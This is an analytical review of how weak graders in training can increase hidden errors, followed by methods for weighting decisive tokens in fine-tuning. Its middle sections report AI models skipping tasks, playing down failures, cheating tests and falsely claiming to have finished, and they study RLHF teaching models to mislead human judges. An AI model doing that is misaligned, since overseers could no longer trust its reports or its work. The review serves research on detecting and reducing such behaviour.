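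Graders may also become less reliable as the work improves. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier without access to the right answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems but under 1% of those to the easiest. These figures come from fixed sets of answers, not a training run, and they don't show that both weaknesses affect the same problems. If both did affect the hardest problems, $J$ would be $1 - 0.83 - 0.49 = -0.32$ there, and training would directly favour wrong answers.

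## The case that training on a blind signal makes hidden errors more common

A grader that rejects many right answers can end up rewarding wrong ones, but the third view holds that hidden errors, those the grader misses, can become more common even if the grader passes every right answer and catches most wrong ones. This could happen through removal, where training eliminates visible errors and hidden errors replace some of them. It could also happen through selection, where training teaches the model to write answers that pass, because passing is easier than being right.

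### Removing the errors that the grader sees

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 30% have errors that the grader catches, and 10% have hidden errors that it misses. Training removes the errors the grader catches and scales up everything else in proportion. Right answers then rise to 60/70 of the total, or 86%, and hidden errors rise to 10/70, or 14%. The overall error rate falls from 40% to 14%, but hidden errors are more common than before, and all the remaining errors are hidden.

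As with the answers that divided by $x$, the reward doesn't favour these errors over right answers, which still outnumber them six to one.

The figure of 14% assumes that all questions are alike. Training can only shift probability between answers to the same question, so the result depends on where the errors occur. The same averages of 60%, 30% and 10% can lead to quite different outcomes:

| Before training | Right afterwards | Hidden errors afterwards |
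|---|---|---|
| Every question has the same mix of answers | 86% | 14% |
| A tenth of the questions always get a hidden error, and the rest never do | 90% | 10% |
| Half the questions are easy (95% right, 5% hidden errors) and half are hard (25% right, 60% visible errors, 15% hidden errors) | 79% | 21% |

The last case is probably the most realistic, because hard questions tend to produce errors of every kind. Hidden errors more than double in that case, although they still earn no more reward than right answers.

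A real network also won't scale up its other answers in exact proportion. If it learns to fix the cause of its visible errors, they all become right answers and hidden errors stay at 10%. If it learns only to suppress the symptom, for example by making a broken program stop printing error messages, the visible errors become hidden ones and hidden errors rise to 40%. Shared weights can also make hidden errors less common, as they did for the rare triggers in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

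### Selecting for answers that pass

When a model answers a question it hasn't seen, it relies on habits such as checking a calculation or sounding confident, and training strengthens the habits that earn reward.

Suppose a model can either work through a hard question or bluff. If it works through the質question, it gets the right answer 30% of the time and otherwise fails visibly. If it bluffs, it is never right, but the grader passes its answer 60% of the time, so bluffing earns twice the reward on average. Under the same update rule as before, a model that starts out bluffing on 10% of such questions changes as follows.

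| Time | Bluffs | Right | Hidden errors | Visible errors | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 27% | 6% | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 69% | 9% | 41% | 49% | 51% |
| 20 | 98% | 1% | 59% | 41% | 59% |

Approval rises throughout, while right answers nearly disappear. On an easier question, where working through the problem succeeds 90% of the time, training with the same grader would teach the model to do that work. Selection therefore favours hidden errors only where getting approval is easier than getting the right answer, which is most likely when tasks are hard and graders are weak. A model that can tell easy questions from hard ones could learn to bluff only on the hard ones and work through the rest.

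John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued that models can learn to bluff reliably because graders' biases are predictable. When work is hard to verify, an answer that plays to those biases, for instance by flattering the grader, can outscore a good one, so reinforcement learning will favour such answers. This argument requires the grader's errors to be systematic rather than random. Wentworth expects the same systems to make verifiable breakthroughs in physics or biology while producing plausible but poor work on alignment, the problem of ensuring that AI systems do what people intend. If he is right, their success in physics or biology would be little reason to trust their alignment work.

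As evidence, he points out that models do best in mathematics and programming competitions, where answers are easiest to check. That fits his argument, but the same pattern would appear if a poor reward merely taught models less than a good one. *Counterarguing johnswentworth on RL from human feedback* objects that whether models learn to deceive their graders is an empirical question. In the example above, the answer depends on the 30% and the 60%, and theory doesn't supply either number.

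### Mistakes in automated research

In a May 2026 paper, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute apply this reasoning to a plan for using AI agents to do alignment research. Each generation of agents would help decide whether the next is safe. The agents would mainly produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. The paper assumes that the agents are not trying to sabotage the research.

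The argument starts from "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding whether an honesty test on a current model gives much evidence about a far more capable one. Deciding whether a photograph shows a bus is also fuzzy, but it is easy to supervise. If people train agents on their own approval of hard-to-supervise work, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that people notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated where reviewers are worst at spotting them.

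Training can concentrate hidden errors just by removing the visible ones. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that optimisation could make errors harder to spot over time, which would require something like selection for hidden errors. They cite developers' evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Honest work can't succeed on an impossible task, so bluffing should have its greatest advantage there. But the testers caught the behaviour, and the figures don't compare models before and after training, so they are weak evidence on whether hidden errors are becoming more common.

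Human researchers also seek reviewers' approval, so the difference is one of degree. Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to find. Agents may make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce a lot of work quickly, which pressures reviewers to hurry. Bowkis and colleagues conclude only that AI-generated research could contain more errors after review than comparable human research, and they don't measure the errors in either.

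Scientists usually deal with undetected errors through iteration. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but they eventually abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues note that this process works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. They think it may fail in alignment because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. People could then discover the error through a catastrophe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the same institute's alignment team, also emphasises the lack of tasks where researchers can safely try something, observe the outcome and update.

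More research of the same kind might not reveal the error either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and each of ten favourable papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption, which still has a 10% chance of being false after the results are in, and the papers provide no evidence about scheming if it is false. The probability is then about 5%, or roughly 50 times higher, even if the papers contain no other mistakes.

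This part of the argument is strongest for errors that only a disaster would reveal. In much alignment research, errors can be found in other ways. For example, someone who repeats an experiment on a small model can discover that the original analysis was faulty.

### Overselling by current models

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes behaviour that he attributes to this kind of training. He mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks whose results were hard to check. The models often skipped parts of a task, played down problems and reported that they had finished.

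In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can work on several things at once. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

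He found this pattern repeatedly. A model didn't mention a flaw in a dataset when he asked to see some examples, but identified it at once when he asked whether there were any issues. Another ran a script to set up some computers and saw it fail, but reported that the task was done. On some kinds of very hard tasks that lacked a clean automatic check, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

Greenblatt suspects that poor rewards on hard-to-check tasks are the main cause. The parts that models skipped tended to be those where they were likely to fail and the omission wasn't obvious. He guesses that training rewarded them for leaving out such parts without saying so. He attributes most of the behaviour to a collection of learned habits, and doesn't think the models were following a deliberate plan to deceive him. This resembles the selection example, where the model needs only a habit that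 earns more reward than honest work.

Selection can also happen without changing the model's weights. Greenblatt sometimes had several copies of a model attempt a task and used an AI reviewer to choose among the attempts. He noticed that reviewers' ratings could correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because attempts that involved cheating accomplished less but looked better. He also thinks he saw more cheating when he used such methods, though he used them on larger tasks, where cheating may be more common anyway.

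His account is useful because he checked the work closely, but it can't establish the cause. It comes mainly from his own experience with one company's models, and he says his usage was unusual and likely to make these problems more frequent. He couldn't compare versions of the models from before and after the relevant training. He also acknowledges that some failures may reflect a lack of ability. Many were hidden only from someone who relied on the model's summary, since a direct question often exposed them.

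### An experiment with human graders

Wen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to imitate people's judgements and another model trains on its scores.

Wen and colleagues trained models on two tasks. In one, Llama-2-7B, a small open model, read a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. They trained it with two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and one that had learned from general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other task, a small coding model wrote programs and received a reward if they passed the two easiest tests for the problem, out of an average of 34. The researchers chose this reward to imitate people, who usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

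They then recruited 35 people to judge answers to the questions and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes to judge each answer, and could read the passage as they did so. They had ten minutes for each program, which they could run. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
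|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed. The last column doesn't show that hidden errors became more common among all outputs. In the 60/30/10 example, removing the visible errors raises the share of wrong answers that pass from 25% to 100%, but hidden errors rise only from 10% to 14% of all outputs.

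The other figures make it possible to work out the change in hidden errors. Let $H$ be the share of all outputs that are wrong and approved, and $F$ the share that are right and rejected. The judges' error rate is $H + F$, and approval minus accuracy is $H - F$. Adding the two gives

$$\Delta H = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta\,\text{error rate} + \Delta\,\text{approval} - \Delta\,\text{accuracy}\right).$$

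For the questions with the general reward model, accuracy fell by 1.8 points, so hidden errors rose by $\Delta H = (7.4 + 9.4 + 1.8)/2 = 9.3$ points. Visible errors fell by 7.5 points, and the share of answers that were right and approved rose by only 0.1 points. For the programs, if accuracy stayed the same, hidden errors rose by about 14 points.

If all questions were alike, removal would have increased approved right answers and hidden errors by the same proportion. It clearly didn't, which suggests selection, although a mix of easy and hard questions could explain some of the difference.

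The judges apparently didn't become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a judge wrote, whereas the original model's usually failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

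Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers and the full set of tests. Accuracy improved, and the models misled judges far less often. This is good evidence that the imperfect reward contributed to the effect.

### What the re-examination found

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) re-examined the code and found serious problems with the question-answering experiments. The training program cut each passage to fit a limit of about 480 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all. The model being trained could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, so persuasive writing was one of the few things the model could still learn.

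When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. They then gave both models the whole passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. In the original experiment, the reward had risen while accuracy fell slightly, from about 52% to 50%.

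The missing text doesn't explain the whole result. When the researchers restored it and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The change of model or the added reasoning must therefore have contributed to that part of the result. The researchers didn't have the computing budget to separate the two effects.

Wen and colleagues said they had limited the information intentionally, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole passage either. An appendix table in the original paper lists the reward model's inputs for similar arguments, and the passage isn't among them, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission. The judges in the earlier work also had other help in deciding whether an argument was correct, so the setup was a poor imitation of ordinary RLHF, whether or not it was deliberate.

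The re-examination didn't repeat the study with human judges, so it shows that the corrected model was right more often, but not whether its remaining errors were harder to spot. If people had approved 46.7% of the wrong answers before training, as they did in the original study, hidden errors would have made up about 24% of all answers. After training, 28% of the answers were wrong, so hidden errors would have become more common only if people approved more than 85% of those wrong answers. That seems unlikely, but nobody measured it.

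The programming result holds up better. Chandna and colleagues found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short for length, and that a limit of 384 tokens on the model's output may have encouraged dense code. They didn't rerun this experiment. But most descriptions were complete, and the reward had the blind spot that Wen and colleagues intended, since a program could pass the two easiest tests and fail the rest. The result is still reasonable evidence that a model can learn to exploit a weak check in a way that also fools people.

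The question-answering result still shows that training can increase hidden errors in an extreme case, where the model can't find the right answer and its grader can't recognise it. The result no longer supports the broader claim that this happens under standard RLHF. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

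### Errors that come to light later

Many hidden errors come to light later. Events prove forecasts wrong, faulty code fails in use, and bad business plans lose money. Developers can collect these results and train on them, so the training signal may reveal an error months after grading missed it.

Later results needn't reveal every error to reverse the effect of selection. In the earlier example, bluffs passed 60% of the time and honest work earned a reward 30% of the time. If later results expose more than half of the bluffs that passed, and those bluffs count as failures, bluffing earns less than honest work. Developers can also train a grader to predict the later results, so they don't have to wait for them every time.

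But delayed results are scarce, and it can be hard to tell which of many decisions caused a failure. These results also come mostly from work that someone approved and used. Some questions have no later result at all. Experts may still disagree years later about whether a line of alignment research was sound, and this is the kind of judgement that most concerns Bowkis and colleagues. Greenblatt raises the possibility that training on results from real use could even teach a model to hide its errors for longer.

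Companies have a strong commercial reason to improve their graders, because customers don't want software that reports skipped work as finished. In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. These forecasts are for tasks about as hard to check, and about as close to the limits of the models' abilities, as the ones he was using. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work.

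Whether safety research benefits therefore depends on how companies solve the problem. If they collect better labels for commercially valuable tasks that are fairly easy to check, the improvement may not carry over. If they find general methods that make models try equally hard on everything, it probably will, at least for models that aren't scheming. Greenblatt expects commercial incentives to help considerably but not to be enough. Progress will probably be greatest on errors that customers eventually notice.

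### Telling removal from selection

An experiment could distinguish the two mechanisms by counting visible and hidden errors before and after training on tasks with an answer key that neither the model nor its grader can see. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of tasks for studying hard-to-supervise work, and both would suit this experiment. One is tasks that experts can judge easily but non-experts can't, with non-experts as the graders. The other is completed research too recent for the model to have learned the results.

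The researchers would sample many answers to each question, have the same kind of grader mark them all and compare the marks with the answer key. They would then calculate the ratio of hidden errors to approved right answers on each question. Removal leaves that ratio unchanged and selection raises it. If the ratio falls, the model is learning to avoid errors that nobody scored, as the second view predicts. Averages over all questions aren't enough, because in the example with easy and hard questions, removal alone changed the overall ratio from one in six to more than one in four.

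Training a second copy of the model with the answer key as its reward would show how many of the hidden errors the model could have learned to avoid. Wen and colleagues made this kind of comparison, but they judged one output per question from each model, so we can't calculate the ratio for individual questions from their data.

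## Does giving decisive tokens more weight correct the errors?

Changing how much each token counts cannot help with an error that the grader misses altogether, but it might help with a diluted one. A training program can multiply each token's cross-entropy loss by a weight $m_t$ and choose larger weights for the decisive tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} m_t \log p_t.$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the right token at position $t$, and ordinary training sets every weight to 1. If a tenth of the tokens are decisive and get a weight of 5, their share of the total weight rises from 10% to 36%. If all other tokens get a weight of zero, the decisive tokens' share rises to 100%. If dilution is the obstacle, both changes should remove errors that plain fine-tuning leaves. Both are difficult to apply because the decisive tokens in ordinary text aren't marked.

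### Tokens that depend on distant text

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, look for tokens that a model predicts better when it can read further back. Let $l_i$ be all the text before token $x_i$, and let $s_i$ be only the last few thousand tokens of it. The long-short difference is

$$\text{LSD}(x_i) = \log P(x_i \mid l_i) - \log P(x_i \mid s_i).$$

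In their illustration, a text mentions early on that Sarah has a dog named Buddy, and much later that she plays with Buddy. The model gives the later "Buddy" a probability of 0.8 given the whole text, but 0.1 given only the end of it. The log probabilities differ by $\log 8$, or about 2.08, which marks "Buddy" as a key token.

They tested this on LongEval, a benchmark in which the model reads a long list of labelled numbers and has to report one of them, so the answer tokens are known. The long-short difference distinguished these from other tokens with 85.6% accuracy. Excluding tokens that the model predicted badly even with the full text raised the accuracy to 98.2%.

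Their metric, LongPPL, is perplexity over the key tokens alone. If $S$ is the set of key tokens, then

$$\text{LongPPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \log P(x_i \mid l_i)\Big).$$

A separate, stronger model chooses the tokens in $S$. A token qualifies if the distant text multiplies its probability by more than $e^2$ (about 7.4) and raises it above $e^{-2}$ (about 0.135). Fang and colleagues computed LongPPL for nine models on 50 government reports and compared it with the models' scores on three long-text benchmarks. A correlation close to −1 would be ideal.

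| Metric | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| LongPPL with gradual weights | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |

Nine models is a small sample, but the contrast with plain perplexity is large and appears on all three benchmarks. The contrast remained when a model with eight billion weights chose the key tokens instead of one with 72 billion, but not when each model chose its own.

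LongPPL works less well for other purposes. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, trained Gemma-3 4B on solutions to grade-school word problems written in 14 styles. They wanted to know which measure of the training solutions best predicted the model's accuracy afterwards. Plain perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with accuracy, compared with 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL. (They reversed the sign, so higher is better here.)

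Prasad and colleagues suggest that the solutions were too short for a correction for distant text to help, but eight of the 14 styles averaged more than 256 tokens, the longer of the two cut-offs they used for nearby text. Another possible reason is that decisive tokens in arithmetic often depend on the text just before them. In "17 × 6 = 102", the result depends on the two numbers to its left, so LongPPL would probably leave it out. Prasad and colleagues also compared sets of training data for one model, whereas Fang and colleagues compared different models, so the two results don't contradict each other. But Prasad and colleagues' result does suggest that a token can be decisive without depending on distant text.

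### Weighting those tokens in training

Fang and colleagues turn the same idea into a loss function, LongCE. Each token gets the weight

$$m_i = \min\left(\frac{P(x_i \mid l_i)}{P(x_i \mid s_i)},\; 5\right),$$

and the model in training supplies both probabilities itself. These are the gradual weights that did poorly as a metric. The researchers fine-tuned three models on long texts and compared LongCE with ordinary cross-entropy. These are the scores after 200 training steps, with ordinary cross-entropy on the left of each arrow.

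| Model and training text | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, books, first position method | 26.9 → 28.2 | 24 → 46 | 42.7 → 49.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, books, second position method | 25.4 → 25.8 | 26 → 42 | 35.7 → 36.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, scientific papers | 23.8 → 25.0 | 14 → 16 | 51.9 → 58.6 |
| Mistral-7B, scientific papers | 28.4 → 31.1 | 12 → 26 | 42.9 → 43.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, scientific papers | 28.2 → 28.9 | 14 → 18 | 52.3 → 62.5 |

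The two position methods adapt a model to texts longer than those it first trained on. Computing the second probability for every token adds about 80% overhead to training, although other settings reduced this to 36%.

All 15 comparisons favour LongCE. The LongEval column is particularly relevant because reporting the wrong number is a decisive error. In the first row, the frequency of this error fell from 76% to 54%. The exact size of that gain is uncertain because the test seems to have been small. Every LongEval score is a multiple of two percentage points, which suggests 50 questions. The gain would then be 11 questions in the first row and one in the third.

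LongCE doesn't give the most weight to the tokens that the model gets most wrong. The gradient on the right token's logit has a size of $m(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability with the full text. Three made-up tokens show what follows from this:

| Probability with full text | Probability with nearby text | Weight | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
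| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

LongCE pushes the model hardest where it has already half learned to use the distant text. A "not" that the model would almost certainly drop gets no extra weight, and if the distant text misleads the model, the token gets less weight than in ordinary training. LongCE can therefore make a decisive error rarer by strengthening a skill the model partly has, but it helps little with an error the model makes consistently.

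### Replacing a token to see whether the answer survives

A more direct way to find decisive tokens is to change them and see what happens. Ruan and colleagues do this in Critical Token Fine-tuning, which has four steps:

1. The model solves each problem in GSM8K's training set by greedy decoding, and the researchers keep the solutions that end in the right answer.
2. At each position of a solution, they replace the model's token with its second choice and let the model write the rest again. They then do the same with its third choice.
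3. If both new solutions end in a wrong answer, they mark the original token as critical.
4. They fine-tune the model on the original solutions, with a weight of 1 for critical tokens and 0 for all others.

Replacing "calculate" with "determine", for instance, usually leaves the answer correct, so "calculate" is not critical. Between 6.7% and 11.6% of tokens were critical, depending on the model. The rewrites from every position in a solution can run in parallel. For Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the time for 1,000 solutions from 13 hours to half an hour on eight graphics processors.

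The table gives average accuracy over eleven mathematics benchmarks. For two of the columns, the researchers trained on the same number of tokens but chose them differently. One column is for the tokens with the highest entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and the other is for the tokens that received the most attention.

| Model | Before | All tokens | High entropy | High attention | Critical tokens |
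|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.3 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 51.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 61.1 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 63.5 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 27.8 | 38.7 | 37.8 | 36.7 | 39.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 33.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 42.3 |

The gain over training on all tokens ranges from 6.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.5 for LLaMA3.1-8B. The LLaMA gain comes entirely from one benchmark of questions about tables, where accuracy rose from 49.2% to 57.2%. Average accuracy on the other ten benchmarks fell from 37.6% to 37.4%. Ruan and colleagues tried nine combinations of batch size and learning rate for each method and reported the best, so a half-point difference is weak evidence of an improvement.

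### Decisive tokens, or the tokens left alone?

Critical Token Fine-tuning both concentrates training on decisive tokens and stops training on the other 90% or so. The second change might help by itself, whichever tokens are still trained, because ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model towards one particular wording even where many would work.

The results for the other two selections suggest that this explains part of the gain. On Qwen2.5-7B, training on high-entropy tokens gained 2.6 points over training on all tokens, about 40% of the gain from critical tokens. Training on high-attention tokens gained the same amount, but it is doubtful that this is independent evidence. The two selections have identical scores on five of the eleven benchmarks and differ by at most 0.3 points on the others, which is surprisingly close for different sets of tokens.

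Training on critical tokens still did better than both alternatives on every model, by 1.4 to 3.8 points over the better one. On LLaMA and OLMo, the alternatives did worse than training on all tokens. Choosing the right tokens therefore seems to matter too. The baselines don't include a random selection of the same size, which would be a cleaner control because high-entropy tokens may be unusually good or bad to train on.

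Much of the benefit may also come from training on numbers, which make up more than 80% of the critical tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's solutions. When Ruan and colleagues trained that model on all numbers, without testing which ones were critical, its accuracy was between the results for all tokens and for critical tokens. For LLaMA, where only a little over half of the critical tokens are numbers, training on numbers alone did much worse than training on all tokens.

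Whatever the source of the gain, the method trains only on correct solutions, not on the model's mistakes. The model wrote these solutions by greedy decoding, so every critical token was already its first choice. The model was also about as confident in these tokens as in others. Qwen2.5-7B gave critical tokens an average probability of 0.905 and other tokens 0.904.

Raising the probability of a correct token that the model already ranks first can still prevent errors, because the small chances of sampling a wrong token add up over an answer. But a decisive token that the model consistently gets wrong never enters the training data, so any correction has to carry over from training on other problems. The improvement on benchmarks other than GSM8K suggests that some correction does carry over.

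One extension comes closer to training on mistakes. Greedy decoding had left 1,459 GSM8K problems unsolved, and Qwen2.5-7B solved 1,334 of them when the researchers sampled up to 100 solutions for each. Testing tokens by rewriting each solution from every position was no longer practical, because the model's own greedy continuations tended to fail. The researchers instead marked the 15% of tokens whose probability had risen most between the original model and the one already trained on critical tokens. With selective training, adding these solutions raised the average from 59.2% to 59.9%. With training on all tokens, adding them improved GSM8K by 1.8 points but lowered the average by 0.4. This slightly favours selective training, but 0.7 points is a small gain from adding problems that the model had previously failed.

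### Lowering the probability of marked errors

Another approach is to train on the errors themselves. Professional translators mark the faulty passages in entries to an annual machine-translation competition and label each by type and severity. In *Learning from Others’ Mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) used about 59,000 of these marked translations to fine-tune two small models, one for English to German and one for Chinese to English. They call the method Training with Annotations.

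It treats the tokens before the first marked error in the usual way, with cross-entropy. For a marked passage, it uses a loss that grows with the passage's probability:

$$L_{\text{error}} = -|w| \log(1 - P), \qquad P = \prod_{t \in \text{passage}} p_t.$$

The severity weight $|w|$ is 5 for a major error, 1 for most minor errors and 0.1 for minor punctuation errors. Unmarked tokens after the first error don't count, because the text before them already contains a mistake that the model should learn to avoid.

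The loss applies to the whole passage because not every token in it is at fault. Suppose a translation has "a blessing in disguise" where it should have "a blessing in adversity", and the model splits "disguise" into "dis" and "guise". Once "dis" is there, "guise" is the right continuation. Differentiating the loss shows that the downward push on the logit of token $t$ is

$$|w| \, \frac{P}{1-P} \, (1 - p_t).$$

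If "dis" has a probability of 0.4 and "guise" 0.98, then $P$ is 0.392. With a weight of 1, the push is 0.39 on "dis" and 0.01 on "guise", so nearly all of it goes to the token where the translation went wrong. Penalising each token separately with $-\log(1-p_t)$ would make the push equal to $p_t$, or 0.40 on "dis" and 0.98 on "guise", so most of the correction would go to "guise" instead.

The push also disappears as $P$ approaches zero, so training doesn't keep correcting errors that the model wouldn't make anyway. A simpler loss, $\log P$, keeps pushing down passages that are already improbable, and it did much worse in both languages.

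Zhang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time and measured translation quality with MetricX, an automatic metric on which lower scores are better.

| Training | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| None on these translations | 4.20 | 4.94 |
| Cross-entropy on all tokens | 3.57 | 4.25 |
| Without the marked errors | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| With a penalty on the marked errors | 3.33 | 4.09 |
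| Without the text after the first error | 2.94 | 4.09 |

For German, dropping the text after the first error accounted for about 60% of the improvement over ordinary training, and the penalty on marked errors accounted for about a quarter. For Chinese, most of the improvement came from no longer imitating the errors, and the penalty's further effect was not statistically significant. So leaving tokens out contributed more than penalizing errors.

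Using the location of errors did help in German. With human reference translations added to the data, the full method scored 2.88, compared with 3.16 for a version that penalised the whole translation if it contained any error. But discarding every translation with a marked error and training on the rest scored 2.95. For Chinese, all three scores were between 3.97 and 4.00.

These scores don't show whether the marked kinds of error became less common. MetricX was trained on translators' marks from the same two years of the competition, so its scores may be biased towards a model trained on them too, although a second measure without that overlap gave mostly similar results. Zhang and colleagues had people mark the errors in translations by a model that had not yet trained on the annotations, to test an automatic annotator. Repeating this after training would have given a before-and-after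 count for each type of error.

Some related methods weight tokens in preference training, where the model learns from pairs of outputs in which one is labelled as better. Zhang and colleagues tried the standard method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), on pairs built from the translators' scores. In German, it did worse than cross-entropy on all tokens, perhaps because a preference between two whole translations doesn't identify which words were at fault. According to Ruan and colleagues, TIS-DPO (2025) estimates how much each token contributed by comparing the predictions of two additional models, one trained to favour good outputs and one to favour bad ones. They also describe cDPO, which can estimate a token's importance from 64 continuations at each position. Both methods are meant to infer the location of errors from a preference, whereas translators mark it directly.

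### When improbable tokens count for less

Dilution suggests giving more weight to tokens that the model predicts badly. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, find that strong models often learn better with less weight on them. They study a family of loss functions with a parameter $\alpha$:

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1 - p^\alpha}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{size of gradient on the right token's logit} = p^\alpha (1-p).$$

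As $\alpha$ approaches zero, $f_\alpha$ becomes cross-entropy. At $\alpha = 1$, the loss is $1-p$ and the gradient is $p(1-p)$. A right token with a probability of 0.01 has a gradient of 0.0099, instead of 0.99 under cross-entropy. In the earlier example with one badly predicted token among 1,000, that token's gradient would fall from 20 times that of each other token to about a fifth. The loss still reveals the error, since it is 0.99 for that token and 0.05 for each of the others. But the token's gradient is so small that training does very little to correct the error.

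Despite this, $1-p$ did much better in mathematics. Li and colleagues relate its success to how probable the model found the training text beforehand.

| Task and model | Average probability beforehand | Cross-entropy | $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Mathematics, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
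| Letter-art puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2% | 0% |

The puzzles use words drawn in large letters made of typed characters, a format that was rare in the models' earlier training. On these puzzles, training with $1-p$ failed completely because nearly all the correct tokens had probabilities too low to learn from.

In mathematics, cross-entropy did as well as $1-p$ once the researchers left out tokens with a probability below 0.2. In another experiment, the least probable tenth of the tokens caused most of the harm, and training on only the most probable tenth gave the best results. A model has little to learn from tokens it already predicts almost perfectly, so some of this gain probably comes from the model using its existing abilities more consistently.

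This is good evidence against using a token's loss as a guide to its importance. A token in someone else's solution can be improbable because the author phrased a step unusually or made a mistake, and the answer may not depend on it. It is weaker evidence against giving more weight to tokens that are decisive. Critical Token Fine-tuning trains on the model's own first choices, so it also avoids improbable tokens, and the two results are compatible. LongPPL leaves out tokens with probability below 0.135 for a similar reason.

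But averages on mathematics benchmarks could easily hide what happens to a model's confident mistakes. If the model is nearly certain of a wrong drug name, the right name has a very low probability, so $1-p$ is about as high for it as for an odd choice of words.

### Weights that reinforce themselves

Training with $1-p$ gives the same gradient as cross-entropy with each token weighted by its current probability, a method known as Dynamic Fine-Tuning. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) lists several newer related methods, including ProFit, which keeps only tokens above a probability threshold, and EAFT, which gives more weight to tokens where the model's predictions have high entropy.

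Most of these methods calculate the weights from the model being trained, so the weights change as it learns. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions with Dynamic Fine-Tuning and tracked the probabilities of the correct tokens in 64 other examples. They sorted these tokens into five groups by their probability before training. Tokens in the top groups soon had probabilities close to one, while the typical probability of a correct token in the bottom group fell towards zero.

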